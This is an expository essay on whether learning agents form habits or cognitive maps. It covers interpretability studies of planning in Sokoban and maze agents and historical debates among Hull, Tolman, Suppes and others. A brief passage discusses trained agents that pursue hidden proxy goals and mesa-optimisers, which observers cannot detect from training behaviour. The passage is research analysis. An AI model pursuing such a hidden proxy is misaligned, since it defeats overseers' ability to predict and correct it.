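### Plans in a Sokoban agent

The most detailed studies of this kind concern Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that plays on an eight-by-eight board with four boxes and four targets. The agent always has the same goal, so the theorem about agents with many goals doesn't apply to it.

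The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a type of network that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. The network updates these numbers three times before each move, in steps called ticks. Bush and colleagues trained it by reinforcement on 250 million moves. Its design includes no explicit model of the game or search through possible moves. Yet DRC agents outperform MuZero at Sokoban, and they solve more puzzles if they get extra time before their first move.

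Such behaviour suggests planning, but clever rules of thumb might also produce it. Bush and colleagues set three conditions for planning: the agent must form possible sequences of future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on the result. They guessed that the agent would form its plans square by square, using two concepts:

- **Agent approach direction:** whether the agent will step onto this square again and, if so, from which direction it will next do so.
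- **Box push direction:** whether a box will be pushed off this square and, if so, in which direction the next one will go.

Each concept has five possible values for a square: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill it in only after the game ended.

Bush and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict these values from the agent's internal numbers. The smallest probes used only the 32 numbers that a layer stores for one square. These probes had 160 adjustable weights, so they could do little computation of their own. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on another 1,000. The agent never returns to most squares, so a probe could get high accuracy by always predicting "never". The researchers therefore used a score that counts all five answers equally.

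For comparison, the researchers trained the same kinds of probe on the board as the agent sees it. The probes that read the agent's internal numbers did far better, and also giving them the numbers for the eight surrounding squares barely helped. So the agent has already computed these predictions and stores each one at the matching square. The comparison does not show how the agent computed them. A simple probe can't work out a route from the raw board, but a large network that had memorized many patterns might.

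Bush and colleagues next drew the predictions as arrows on the board. The arrows usually formed paths from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, the paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. In some examples the agent started on an obvious route that turned out to be blocked and replaced it with a longer one. In others it switched a box to a different target. Holding the agent still for five steps gave it 15 extra ticks, during which the arrows became better predictions of its later moves. Arrows also appeared on boards unlike any in training, including some where walls appeared or vanished during play.

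These examples fit a search that corrects itself, but they do not show that the arrows guide the agent. Bush and colleagues tested whether they do by changing the arrows. They designed 25 puzzles in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 25 in which it could push the last box by a short or a long route. Rotating and reflecting these gave 200 puzzles of each type. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they added patterns of similar size from untrained probes.

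| Layer changed | Agent's route: trained probes | Agent's route: random probes | Box's route: trained probes | Box's route: random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained patterns worked better in every layer, and the difference was clearest in layer 3. The random patterns also redirected the agent surprisingly often, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the short route. Results for the agent's route varied between random probes, with standard deviations of over 30 percentage points.

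Training also provides some evidence. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent after every million moves for the first 50 million. The copies whose arrows the probes could read well also solved more puzzles when given time to compute.

A stimulus-response theorist can describe the same arrows as one of Hull's chains of internal responses, in which the arrow on one square simply triggers the arrow on the next. The interventions rule out the arrows being only a by-product, like the salivation of dogs that could press a lever without salivating, but the arrows could still be a chain that controls behaviour. The experimenters weakened the first steps of one route and strengthened the first step of another, which in Hull's habit family would also make an animal switch routes.

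The two concepts describe only what the agent is going to do, but a map should also show what would happen if the agent did something else. Evidence for that knowledge would have to come from how the network produces the arrows.

### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of this process in another DRC agent, trained on ten-by-ten boards. The agent has 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square, and they found that 59 of them directly store parts of a route. In one of these *path channels*, for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will be pushed right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the agent can plan to push two boxes across the same square in different directions at different times.

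The routes grow by means of *kernels*, small grids of weights that determine how the activity on one square affects its neighbours at the next tick. Suppose that a box stands on the first of six squares in a row and that the target is the sixth. In simplified form, the network fills in the route like this:

1. Weights that respond to the box and the target activate "push right" on the first and fifth squares.
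2. A forward kernel passes the activity one square to the right, so the second square becomes active. A backward kernel passes it one square to the left, so the fourth does too.
3. At the next tick, both reach the third square and the route is complete.

Other kernels let a route turn a corner, but their weights are smaller, so the network tends to continue straight on. Walls produce negative activity, which the same kernels carry back along the route until it cancels the route and another can replace it. If two directions compete on a square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between the channels for "down" and "right", two equally good routes both stayed active.

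Unlike the arrows alone, these kernels encode that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right, and the negative activity prevents the network from extending a route through a wall. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as part of a transition model, meaning knowledge of what each action leads to, although they trained the network without giving it one.

They also tested whether the agent depends on the path channels by erasing what these channels had carried over from earlier moments. The agent's success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels can't explain the difference, since erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced success by 41.3%. In another test, the agent solved a puzzle on a 40-by-40 board after they made the kernels 1.4 times stronger. Without that change, it could not keep such long routes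 stable.

Intervening on the path channels also changed the agent's actions more reliably than intervening with the probes. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to make the agent take a different next action at 10,000 moments of play. Changing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the patterns from a box probe. For the agent's own movements, changing the channels worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the probe patterns. Both rates are low partly because these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. The probes did worse because they also relied on channels that vary with the plan without causing anything. Even a very accurate probe may therefore point to the wrong part of a network.

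On the face of it, the kernels support the S-R theory. "Push right" on one square leads to "push right" on the next, and each link in the chain is a weight that training strengthened. The competition between directions resembles Hull's sums for competing routes. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activity in the path channels to cached action values.

Evaluation is also rudimentary. Every move costs the agent a small amount of reward, but the path channels do not record how long a route is. The network usually selects a short route because it connects the box to the target first. Taufeeque and colleagues still consider the network a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning, though its reasoning about length would then consist mostly of selecting whichever route connects first.

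But Hull's chain forms link by link as an animal repeats a particular sequence, while this network applies the same links on boards it has never seen. The network also works backwards from the target before its first move, whereas Hull's anticipatory goal response spreads backwards only over repeated runs through the same maze. A rat that could do what this network does would be able to use routes that had never brought it food, an ability Tolman proposed maps to explain.

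Some of this flexibility comes from the network's design. A network of this type applies the same kernel to every square, so the agent had to learn what a push does, but not that a push works the same way all over the board. The tests also keep the agent's goal fixed, so they show that it can find new routes to targets, but not that it could use the same knowledge to put a box somewhere other than a target.

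### A transformer that takes short cuts

In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a different kind of network, a small transformer (the type used in language models), to find rewards in unfamiliar mazes. During training they showed it the best action for each situation, so unlike the Sokoban agents it did not learn from reward alone. They then fixed its weights, so anything it learned about a new maze had to come from a record of exploration it had not done itself.

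The record consists of *memory tokens*, each of which gives the starting place, action, resulting place and any reward for one step. A final *query token* gives the agent's current place, and the network outputs an action. Each place is represented by a list of ten numbers that is new in every maze, so the network can't recognise places from training.

In an open five-by-five grid, the agent often went straight to the reward after seeing it once in the record. A standard Q-learning agent with the same record did much worse. Even when the record contained only a roundabout route, the transformer chose a shorter one in over 60% of tests, often through squares that the record didn't include. An agent choosing at random would have taken a shorter route in 2%. Fang and Rajan had given nearby squares similar numbers, but removing that similarity made no meaningful difference to their results. This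 weakens the explanation an S-R theorist might offer, that the agent was generalising between nearby squares.

To find out how the agent does this, Fang and Rajan trained linear decoders on its tokens and blocked the query token from reading particular memories. They propose the following method for the grid:

1. The memory tokens read one another. In the first layer they draw mainly on steps taken nearby, and in the second on steps from further away. This fits the separate steps together into a single layout.
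2. By the second layer, each memory token also holds the position of its squares on the grid and the direction from there to the reward. The network has worked these out and cached them alongside the original experience.
3. The query token compares its own position with that of the reward and gets a direction. Blocking memories near either place harms the agent's choices at this layer.
4. The agent moves in that direction.

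The second set of mazes branches like a family tree. In the test maze there are 127 places, and the reward is at the end of one branch. The best action is to go back towards the root of the tree except at the six places on the way from the root to the reward, where the agent must turn left or right. Here the network caches something else:

1. The memory tokens connect steps backwards from the reward to the root and tag those that lie on this path. The tags can be decoded first near the two ends of the path and only later in the middle.
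2. The tokens also store the reverse of each recorded action. If the explorer went from a left-hand branch back towards the root, the token holds the information that the way back in is to the left.
3. At the moment of choice, the query token looks for tagged memories of the present place. If it finds one, it reads off the turn.
4. If it finds none, the agent goes back towards the root.

Fang and Rajan checked this by letting the query token read only a few memories in the last layer. Memories of the current location were enough for a correct choice if they lay on the path to the reward, whichever direction the explorer had been walking. Memories of that location that were off the path made the choices worse.

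Fang and Rajan concluded that the method is neither model-free nor model-based in the usual sense. A model-free agent should store values that rise towards the reward. In the tree mazes, they could decode such values only within two or three steps of the reward. In the grid they could decode values everywhere, but these matched the straight-line distance to the reward more closely than they matched values based on the agent's actual moves. A model-based agent should use information about the places between itself and the reward when it chooses. This agent drew mostly on memories from near its own position and near the reward, and it still chose correctly when they blocked the memories from in between.

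This is good evidence that the agent does not trace a route at the moment of choice, but it does not rule out earlier planning. By the time the query token reads the memories, they have already exchanged information, and in the tree mazes they have marked the path from the reward to the root. That is much like a search done in advance, as in a successor-representation agent that uses replay.

The S-R theorist has an answer for each maze. In the tree, a tagged memory links a cue to a response, such as turning left at a particular place. The network forms this link in one pass rather than through repeated reward, but the link is all it needs to choose. In the grid, the direction to the reward is a mediator, and "head that way" is a response to it, much like "go west" in the 1946 cross-shaped maze. This rule works in the grid because there are no internal walls.

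However, even if the direction in the grid counts as a mediator, it depends on a map of the grid. The network computes the direction by fitting separate experiences into one layout, and the direction indicates which way to go, which Hull's r_G could not do.

The blocking experiments support this account by showing which memories the agent needs and ruling out the idea that it simply follows the recorded route square by square. They don't show that the agent steers by the decoded direction. To test that, an experimenter would have to change the direction inside the network, leave the memories unchanged, and see whether the agent turned.

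## The case that mediator and map are the same theory

If theorists can add mediators freely, they can describe the Sokoban network or the maze transformer in stimulus-response terms, and the description will fit whatever the network does. Defenders of maps can likewise call almost any habit an expectation. Some psychologists therefore suspected that the two theories differed only in vocabulary.

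### Two analyses of a rat and a string

An exchange from 1937 and 1938 shows how this could happen. Tolman had described rats that learned to pull in a pan of food by a string. He analysed the learning both as conditioning and as expectation, and concluded that only expectation fitted.

The training started with a hungry rat eating from the pan. The experimenter drew the pan slowly away, and the rat, with a foot on the edge, pulled it back. When the pan moved further off, the rat scrabbled for it and sometimes caught the string in its paw or mouth. As the experimenter gradually increased the distance, the rat learned to pull the pan in from 50 cm away. Tolman reasoned that if this were conditioning, the string would stand in for the food, so the rat should respond to the string by eating or doing something similar, but the rat pulled it instead.

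Edwin Guthrie, an S-R theorist at the University of Washington, thought Tolman had chosen the wrong response. Unlike Hull, Guthrie believed that a stimulus becomes linked to whatever the animal does in its presence, with or without reward. In *Tolman on Associative Learning*, he pointed out that an untrained rat already pulls back a pan that is slipping from under its foot and seizes a string that someone jiggles. The experimenter had used such tricks to make the rat pull while it was hungry and could see the string but not reach the pan. After a few repetitions, the rat pulled in that situation without the tricks.

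Guthrie held that food matters mainly because it protects the link between the string and pulling. A rat that pulled on a very long string would eventually tire and do something else, which would replace pulling as its response to the string. A full meal ends the hunger before that can happen, so the rat will pull again when it is next hungry, perhaps weeks later. If it gets only a nibble, some salivation and chewing may last until the next trial, and the rat then pulls "with a set to eat". Guthrie accepted that the string had then become a sign of food, but objected that Tolman needed an extra principle to explain how expecting food leads to moving a muscle.

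In *A Reply to Professor Guthrie*, Tolman conceded that conditioning could begin from several stimuli and responses, and that animals learn many stupid things. He too described an expectation as a "set", though he meant a set for a sequence of objects, and he said that it required neither words nor consciousness. But he thought it would be easier to treat "dumb" conditioning as a kind of expectation than to treat expectation as a kind of conditioning.

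Tolman also felt, from watching the rats, that they first pulled the string in because they had just acquired the expectation, whereas Guthrie thought the pull came first. They disagreed about a fact, but nobody could determine when the expectation formed independently of the pull, and Tolman called his impression "pretty awful anthropomorphism". His better objection was latent learning, in which an animal learns without reward and shows it only once a reward is introduced. Tolman could not see how Guthrie would explain learning that occurred while the animal made correct responses hardly more often than incorrect ones.

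In their 1946 paper on the sunburst maze, Tolman and colleagues conceded that most statements of their theory had turned out to sound "little different" from S-R theory. They meant their short-cut definition of expectation to separate the two theories, but it didn't specify what inside the rat produced the short cut, so a rat with one of Hull's habit families could also meet it. They compared expectation to electric charge because a physicist needs to be able to say when a body has a charge but doesn't need to say what a charge is.

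### Kendler's blind alley

Howard Kendler, who had run latent-learning experiments himself, argued more generally in *"What Is Learned?" A Theoretical Blind Alley* (1952) that terms such as "habit" and "cognitive map" are shorthand for relations between what an experimenter does to an animal and what the animal then does. On this view, two theories that specify the same relations have the same content, even if one theorist pictures a switchboard and the other a map, and someone who asks whether the rat learned a habit or a map is mistaking the shorthand for something inside the rat.

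Whether this is right depends on a distinction that MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) had already drawn in *On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables*. An *intervening variable* only summarises observations. Electrical resistance, for example, summarises how the voltage across a wire relates to the current through it. A *hypothetical construct*, such as the electron, is assumed to exist, so statements about it go beyond the observations that support them.

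Hull's habit strength, H, is an intervening variable. Apart from a constant, it is a product of four factors:

H = F(w) × G(t) × U(t′) × J(N).

Here w is the amount of reward, t is its delay, t′ is the interval between stimulus and response, and N is the number of rewarded trials. MacCorquodale and Meehl noted that the factors could be grouped in 15 ways, with each group named as a variable. The predictions would be the same under all 15 groupings, so the only reason to prefer one is convenience.

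Hull's anticipatory goal response, r_G, is a hypothetical construct, because Hull supposed that the movement or secretion really occurs. Even if Hull could derive every known law of maze learning from r_G, another mechanism might produce the same laws. MacCorquodale and Meehl therefore thought that hypothetical constructs should meet the stricter standard of fitting the findings of neighbouring sciences. They rejected a literal reading of Freud's libido, for example, because the nervous system has no pipes for libido to flow through.

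MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) considered Tolman "almost wholly free" of hypothetical constructs. If so, Hull's theory described what goes on inside the rat, while Tolman's summarised its behaviour. But that same year Tolman placed a "field map" in the rat's brain, which sounds like a hypothetical construct.

Kendler's argument works if habits and maps are both intervening variables. It fails if either is meant to exist inside the animal, because two mechanisms can differ even when they produce the same behaviour. The same distinction applies to cached values. If 8.1 is only a number that a researcher calculates to describe an agent's choices, it is an intervening variable. The claim that the agent stores 8.1 could be false even if the calculation predicts every choice.

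### Suppes's theorem

By the 1960s many linguists held that no S-R theory could explain language, even in principle. Suppes (1969), in *Stimulus-Response Theory of Finite Automata*, replied with a proof that S-R learning is more powerful than it looks. A *finite automaton* is a device with a limited number of internal states. Each input moves it to a state that depends on that input and the state it was in.

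One of Suppes's examples is a rat in a maze with a black or white card at every junction. The experimenter rewards turns according to this table:

| Last turn | Card | Rewarded turn |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Black | Left |
| Left | White | Right |
| Right | Black | Right |
| Right | White | Left |

A black card means "repeat your last turn" and a white card means "switch". A rat that starts with a left turn and makes no mistakes will afterwards turn left whenever it has passed an even number of white cards, so an observer might think it was counting them.

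The rat can't learn this by linking each card to a turn, because either card can call for either turn. Suppes solved this by treating the last response as part of the stimulus. This gives four stimuli, such as "left and black", and the rat needs only one link for each. Suppes reported that two pigeons had learned to behave like a two-state automaton, with errors on well under 1% of their responses. But the pigeons had an external cue for their previous response, so they did not have to remember it.

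The theorem covers any finite automaton that can reach every other state from its starting state. For each one, there is an S-R model that eventually develops the same structure, with a response for every state and a link for every entry in the automaton's table. The proof works because the model never loses a correct link and, while any link is missing, has at least some fixed chance of forming a new one within a certain number of trials. The probability that it has every link therefore approaches 1.

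The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The model's last response is always available as part of the next stimulus.
- After each response, the model learns which response was correct, as when a teacher tells a child that 7 + 5 is 12.
- Every stimulus keeps appearing, and the model sometimes guesses each response.
- The number of trials is unlimited.

Suppes also applied the theorem to plans. In 1960 George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram criticised S-R theory and described plans as hierarchies of units called TOTEs (test, operate, test, exit). A finite automaton can represent any such hierarchy, so an S-R model can come to match it. Suppes concluded that S-R theory could account for intention, plan and purpose in at least one well-defined sense. A planner with a limited memory and fixed rules is itself a finite automaton, so the result is a strong argument that an S-R model can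 reproduce what a planner does.

One objection is that internal states are not always responses. A rat might turn right at the same corner on its way to food or water, and still need to remember which it was after. Nelson (1975), in *Behaviorism, finite automata, and stimulus response theory*, argued that an observer can sometimes describe an automaton's rules completely and still be unable to predict its behaviour without knowing its whole history or its present state.

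Suppes (1975), in *From Behaviorism to Neobehaviorism*, largely agreed with Nelson but thought the main limitation was the second assumption, that the model learns the correct response every time. Suppes and a former student, William Rottmayer, had since worked on a version in which the model makes a series of unobserved internal responses and then learns only whether its final answer was right. This model comes to give the same answers as the automaton, but its internal structure may differ. Suppes added that whether to call the internal responses "responses" or "internal states" was a matter of terminology. So the S-R model gained its flexibility by acquiring the kind of inner state that the original S-R theorists wanted to do without.

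The computer scientist Michael Arbib objected that an animal would never have time to learn all the links. A plan with eight components, each with four possible states, has 4⁸ = 65,536 combined states. Suppes (1969), in *Stimulus-Response Theory of Automata and TOTE Hierarchies*, replied that nobody had shown that any mental task needs so many. Adding two numbers column by column takes only two states, "carry" and "no carry". That is a fair answer about states, but each state can occur with any of 100 pairs of digits, so a child who learned every case separately would need 200 links. Suppes accepted that an animal that had to learn too many states one by one would run out of time.

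### Fodor's objection to mediators

In *Could meaning be an rm?*, Jerry Fodor (1965) questioned whether mediators add anything to S-R theory. He was criticizing theories like Osgood's, in which a fragment of a response gives a word its meaning. If each fragment belongs to just one full response, the full response can replace the fragment wherever the theory mentions it, so the theory explains no more than S-R theory without mediators. But if the same fragment belongs to several responses, it can't determine which of several things the word means. Osgood answered that a mediator is a bundle of components, so the combination could identify the meaning even if other words share some of the components.

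The first half of the argument also applies to mazes. If a hungry rat at the start always has the same internal response and then always turns left, a theorist can leave out that response and link the start directly to the left turn. The mediating response explains more if the turn that follows it depends on where the rat is, with a left turn from one side of the food and a right turn from the other. But a mediator like that is close to what Tolman meant by knowing where the food is.

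### Tables of histories and hidden goals

The modern argument for treating the two theories as one uses a lookup table and does not need conditioning. A planner's choice depends on what it has observed and done so far, so one can list every possible history with the action the planner would take next, or with the probability of each action if it sometimes chooses at random. An agent that only looked up its actions in this table would behave exactly like the planner. In the small maze, it would stop going left after finding that the food had become worthless, because histories that include that discovery have their own entries. The reward-as-cue agent in the two-step task used a very small table of this kind, with one entry for each way the last trial could end.

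Even if an observer assumes that an agent has a model of the world, behaviour may not reveal which model. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) considered an agent that always chooses the best action according to its model, and whose model correctly predicts the effects of its choices in training. They asked what an observer can predict about the agent's choices after something in the environment changes.

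In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. They wrote down two models that agree on everything the observer could see in training. They then supposed that all patients also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that only 40% of them had before. The models' mechanisms give these chances of a good outcome:

| Situation | Treatment A | Treatment B |
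|---|---|---|
| Training, according to both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

An agent with the first model would choose B for patients on the second drug, and an agent with the second model would choose A. Nothing in their earlier behaviour would distinguish them.

Bellot and colleagues also proved exactly when an observer can rule out a choice. Patients who already had the new blood pressure and did well made up 40% of all patients under B and 20% under A, so B has a known advantage of 0.2. But the agent might believe that the 60% of patients who never had that blood pressure would, with it, all do well under A and badly under B. In a simple case like this one, the observer can rule out A only if B's known advantage is greater than the share of patients who never had the new blood pressure. Here 0.2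 − 0.6 = −0.4, so the agent may believe that B is worse by up to 0.4, as in the second model.

Watching the agent in several environments narrows the possibilities. If the observer knows only that some part of the environment will change, the observer can't rule out any choice.

So far the observer has known what the agent is trying to achieve. But the agent might have learned to pursue a proxy, something that merely coincided with success in training. If the observer doesn't know how the proxy relates to success, it can't predict the agent's choices in the new situation. Suppose the observer knows that the proxy is satisfied in at least 90% of the cases where a patient does well. Then the agent can rate B at most 0.64 below A. That limit is too loose to rule out either treatment, but it does narrow the range of possible ratings. The same ambiguity arises in the small maze, where an agent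 that always finds food on the left could be seeking either the food or the left-hand box, and the observer can't tell which from ordinary runs.

This result is compatible with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, in which an observer recovers an agent's model from its choices. The observer can give the agent a great many different goals while the environment's rules stay the same.

### What equal behaviour leaves open

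Two agents that end up behaving alike may have learned at very different speeds. Theorems like Suppes's concern only what happens in the limit, and he came to see this as a serious weakness. He compared them to the theory of computable functions, which answers few of the questions people have about actual computers. He thought a useful theory of learning should predict roughly when a learner will make its last error.

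Speed can also show whether a learner uses a mediator, even one that Fodor's argument would make redundant once learning is complete. Howard and Tracy Kendler later ran experiments to test this. A subject might learn to choose black objects over white ones, whatever their size, and then have to choose either white over black or large over small. If each object has its own link to a response, switching to white should be harder than switching to large, because every link has to change. If the subject has a mediator for colour, switching to white should be easier, because only the response to the mediator has to change. Rats found the switch to white harder, and human adults found it easier. So Howard Kendler himself later found a way to study what a learner had learned.

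The table of histories grows quickly with the number of steps. If an agent can observe any of five things at each of 20 steps, the table needs an entry for each of 5²⁰ possible sequences, or about 95 trillion. A planner needs to store only what leads to what and what each outcome is worth. The larger problem for an S-R theorist is to explain how an animal with limited experience could acquire a table that matches a planner's behavior in every case. Reward can strengthen a response only in situations that the animal has met. When an animal responds correctly to a new history, the theorist has to say which earlier situation the new one resembles, and an experiment can show that answer to be wrong.

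Researchers can also look inside a network. Interventions on the Sokoban agents have shown that particular internal plans help to cause particular moves. As late as 1975 Suppes had doubted that studying the brain would reveal much about complex thought, and he compared it to inspecting a computer's hardware, which doesn't show which programs people will write for it. Evidence from interventions can separate mechanisms that have produced identical behaviour in every test so far. It doesn't settle whether to call the mechanism a map, since the kernels in the Sokoban network fit the descriptions of both a mediator and a map.

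## What changes of reward and layout show about what was learned

Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour in training. To tell them apart, experimenters change something at the end of a route the animal has practised, then observe its first choice at the start, before it has run the route again. In *reward revaluation* they change what an outcome is worth, and in *transition revaluation* they change which state leads to which. In *latent learning* experiments, the animal first explores without reward, and experimenters then introduce a reward and test whether the earlier exploration helps.

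Agents that store different things should pass different tests:

| What the agent stores | Reward revaluation | Transition revaluation | Latent learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cached value | Fails | Fails | None |
| Separate values per reward | Passes if only its appetite has changed | Fails | Only for rewards it met but did not want |
| Latent-state habit | Passes if training included the change | Passes if training included the change | None in an unfamiliar maze |
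| Successor representation (SR) | Passes for places on its usual routes | Fails without new runs or replay | Yes, most if exploration led to the later goal |
| Full model | Passes | Passes | Yes, if exploration covered the maze |

An agent with a latent-state habit can pass either revaluation test if it already knows what to do in the changed situation, so a good test uses a change the animal has never encountered. An agent with separate values, like the one Millidge and colleagues proposed, adjusts when it loses its appetite for a food but not when it finds a box empty.

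### Spoiling the food

The usual reward revaluation test in animals is *outcome devaluation*. In an experiment that Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published in 1981, hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and received a second kind regardless of what they did. The experimenters then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods, until they refused it. When the lever returned, it produced no food, so the rats could not learn anything new about what pressing would bring. Rats made averse to the food they had earned pressed less than rats made averse to the free food. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. A plain cached value, or a habit in Hull's original sense, would have led both groups to press equally.

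Long practice can remove the effect of devaluation. Adams reported in 1982 that rats pressed less after devaluation if they had made only 100 rewarded presses beforehand, but not if they had made 500. The overtrained rats behaved like a model-free agent. Packard and McGaugh's rats changed similarly when they stopped going to a place and began repeating a turn. But in 2010 Yutaka Kosaki and Dickinson found that rats remained sensitive to devaluation after long training if they had earned two foods with two different actions. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that five attempts to produce the overtraining effect in people had failed.

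Hull's followers could explain the 1981 result if the anticipatory goal response, r_G, differs between foods. The lever evokes a fragment of eating the earned food, and the illness has made that fragment unpleasant, so the rat presses less. Dickinson and colleagues made this explanation harder to defend in 1996. Their rats pushed a single upright pole one way for one food and the other way for another. After the experimenters devalued one of the foods, the rats pushed less in the direction that had earned it. The pole looks the same before either push, so the sight of it can't evoke a different fragment for each direction. An S-R theorist would have to say, as Mowrer proposed, that the feeling of starting to push evokes the fragment, but that doesn't explain why the rat starts one push and not the other.

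Cached values do better with outcome devaluation, because an agent that stores a separate value for each combination of action and food would pass the test without any record of what leads to what. The test therefore shows that animals know which kind of reward an action brings, but not that they have a map. Separate values have trouble explaining only finer results, such as the finding that sated rats cut back on the second action of a sequence but not the first.

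### Changed rewards and changed connections in people

An SR and a full model both pass reward revaluation, so Ida Momennejad and colleagues compared reward revaluation with transition revaluation in a 2017 study. In their first experiment, 58 people each played 20 short games. In each game, they watched two sequences of three pictures, which ended in different rewards, and rated which starting picture they preferred. They then watched both sequences again, but only from the middle picture onwards. In eight games, the last pictures had swapped rewards. In another eight, each middle picture now led to the other sequence's last picture. Either swap made the other starting picture the better one. The remaining four games had neither swap. Finally, the participants rated the starting pictures again, without having seen them since the change.

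In *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen, 2024), people scored an average of 0.52 after a change of rewards and 0.45 after a change of transitions, on a scale where 0 means no change of preference and 1 means a complete reversal. The difference is statistically reliable (t = 2.89 with 57 degrees of freedom) but modest, at about 0.38 standard deviations. Both scores were far higher than in the games without a swap. People also took longer to answer after a change of transitions.

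People adjusted to changes in both reward and layout, but not equally, and no single row of the table predicts this pattern. However, a planner might produce it if it learned new rewards faster than new connections.

The second experiment tested this possibility with 88 people, who steered a figure through the rooms of a castle online. Momennejad and colleagues added a third kind of change, *policy revaluation*, in which a large reward appeared in a room that people had learned to avoid. Only a reward changes, so a planner that learns rewards quickly should adjust easily. An SR learned from people's usual routes should fail, because it predicts almost no visits to that room. People found this change about as hard as a change of connections, which was good evidence for an SR. The odds that they switched their first choice were 2.2 times as high after an ordinary change of reward as after a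 change of connections, and 1.9 times as high as after policy revaluation.

In a later and larger study, *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) gave a similar task to 520 people, half of them high-risk drinkers. Participants moved through ten states in a virtual apartment or a virtual bar. They again adjusted far better to changed rewards than to changed transitions, with odds of switching about 25 times as high. But they adjusted to policy revaluation just as well as to ordinary changes of reward, which an SR learned from their usual routes can't explain.

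Musial and colleagues consider two explanations. People may have had a full model but updated its rewards faster than its transitions, an explanation the castle experiment had seemed to exclude. Or they may have built an SR at the start of each game, when they had to take each of the four routes once, and then left it unchanged. That SR would cover all the routes equally, including those that people later avoid, but it would still be wrong after the transitions changed.

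The SR-based models fitted people's choices slightly better. People also answered faster after a change of transitions than after a change of rewards (552 milliseconds against 599), whereas a planner should be no faster. However, Musial and colleagues turned to the fixed SR only after their original models had failed, and the response times show the opposite pattern to those from 2017. As a better test, they suggest giving people more practice with the new transitions. A slow planner would improve with this practice, but an SR learner would not, because the practice never begins at the first state.

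High-risk drinkers showed no signs of the rigid, shrunken SR that Shimomura and colleagues proposed as a mechanism of addiction. The researchers had also expected to find these signs, especially in the virtual bar. In the bar, both high-risk and low-risk drinkers adjusted less well to changed rewards, as if they were relying more on cached values.

### Replay, episodic memory or a mixture

Momennejad and colleagues explained their 2017 results by proposing that people average the values from an SR with those from a full model. After transitions change, this average can fall anywhere between the failure of an SR and the success of a planner, so a good fit was easy to get and is only weak evidence that the brain contains both systems.

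People may need only an SR if they correct it by replay, as the simulated agent of Russek and colleagues did. With little time for replay, they would adjust only partly. Momennejad and three colleagues used brain scans to look for such replay in *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* (2018). People whose brain activity showed more signs of replay during rest periods were more likely to change their choices correctly afterwards. This fits the replay explanation, but the correlation doesn't show that replay caused the better choices. The task also changed only rewards, not transitions.

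Giallanza and colleagues produced a similar pattern with episodic memory, the memory of individual events, and no table of predictions. Their model stores each picture it sees as a separate memory, together with the reward and a *context*, a fading trace of the pictures that came before. To evaluate a starting picture, the model works as follows:

1. It recalls a memory that matches the picture and the present context.
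2. It adds the recalled reward to its estimate and updates the context.
3. It uses the new context to recall what came next, and repeats the process.

The context causes errors after a change of transitions. The old memory of the last picture includes a trace of the starting picture, but the new memory doesn't, because the new sequences began in the middle. The model therefore sometimes recalls the old ending. It scored 0.52 after a change of rewards, the same as people, but 0.34 after a change of transitions, compared with 0.45 for people.

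In all three explanations, people keep a direct link between the start and an ending two steps away, even after the ending has changed. The 2017 results are reasonable evidence for such a link, but they can't show whether it is an entry in a table or part of a remembered episode.

A complex enough mediator can also explain these results, though r_G alone can't. In Hull's chains of pure stimulus acts, the starting picture would evoke the internal response to the middle picture, and the sensation from that response would evoke the internal response to the last one. When people see the middle picture followed by a new last picture, the same sensation becomes linked to the new response. The starting picture should then lead to the new ending without anyone seeing the two together. Hull's chain would therefore explain transition revaluation, but only because it stores which event follows which,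 as a map does.

### Rats that learn without reward

Latent learning was the best-known evidence for Tolman's side. In an experiment published in 1929, Blodgett ran hungry rats through a maze with six junctions once a day. One group found food at the end from the first day. Another made many errors until it first found food on the seventh day, but soon afterwards did about as well as the group that had always found food. Tolman and Charles Honzik got a similar result in 1930 with 14 junctions and food from the eleventh day. If reward builds habits, the late groups should have improved as slowly as beginners once they found food. Tolman concluded that they had been learning the maze all along but had no reason to show it.

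S-R theorists replied that these rats may have been rewarded before they found any food, because the experimenters took them out of the maze when they reached the end. The rats' errors had already fallen a little before the food was introduced. Small rewards could have built up the right habits, and the food would then only have increased the rats' motivation to use them. Spence's formula, which separates habit from the motivation produced by an expected reward, predicts this sudden improvement.

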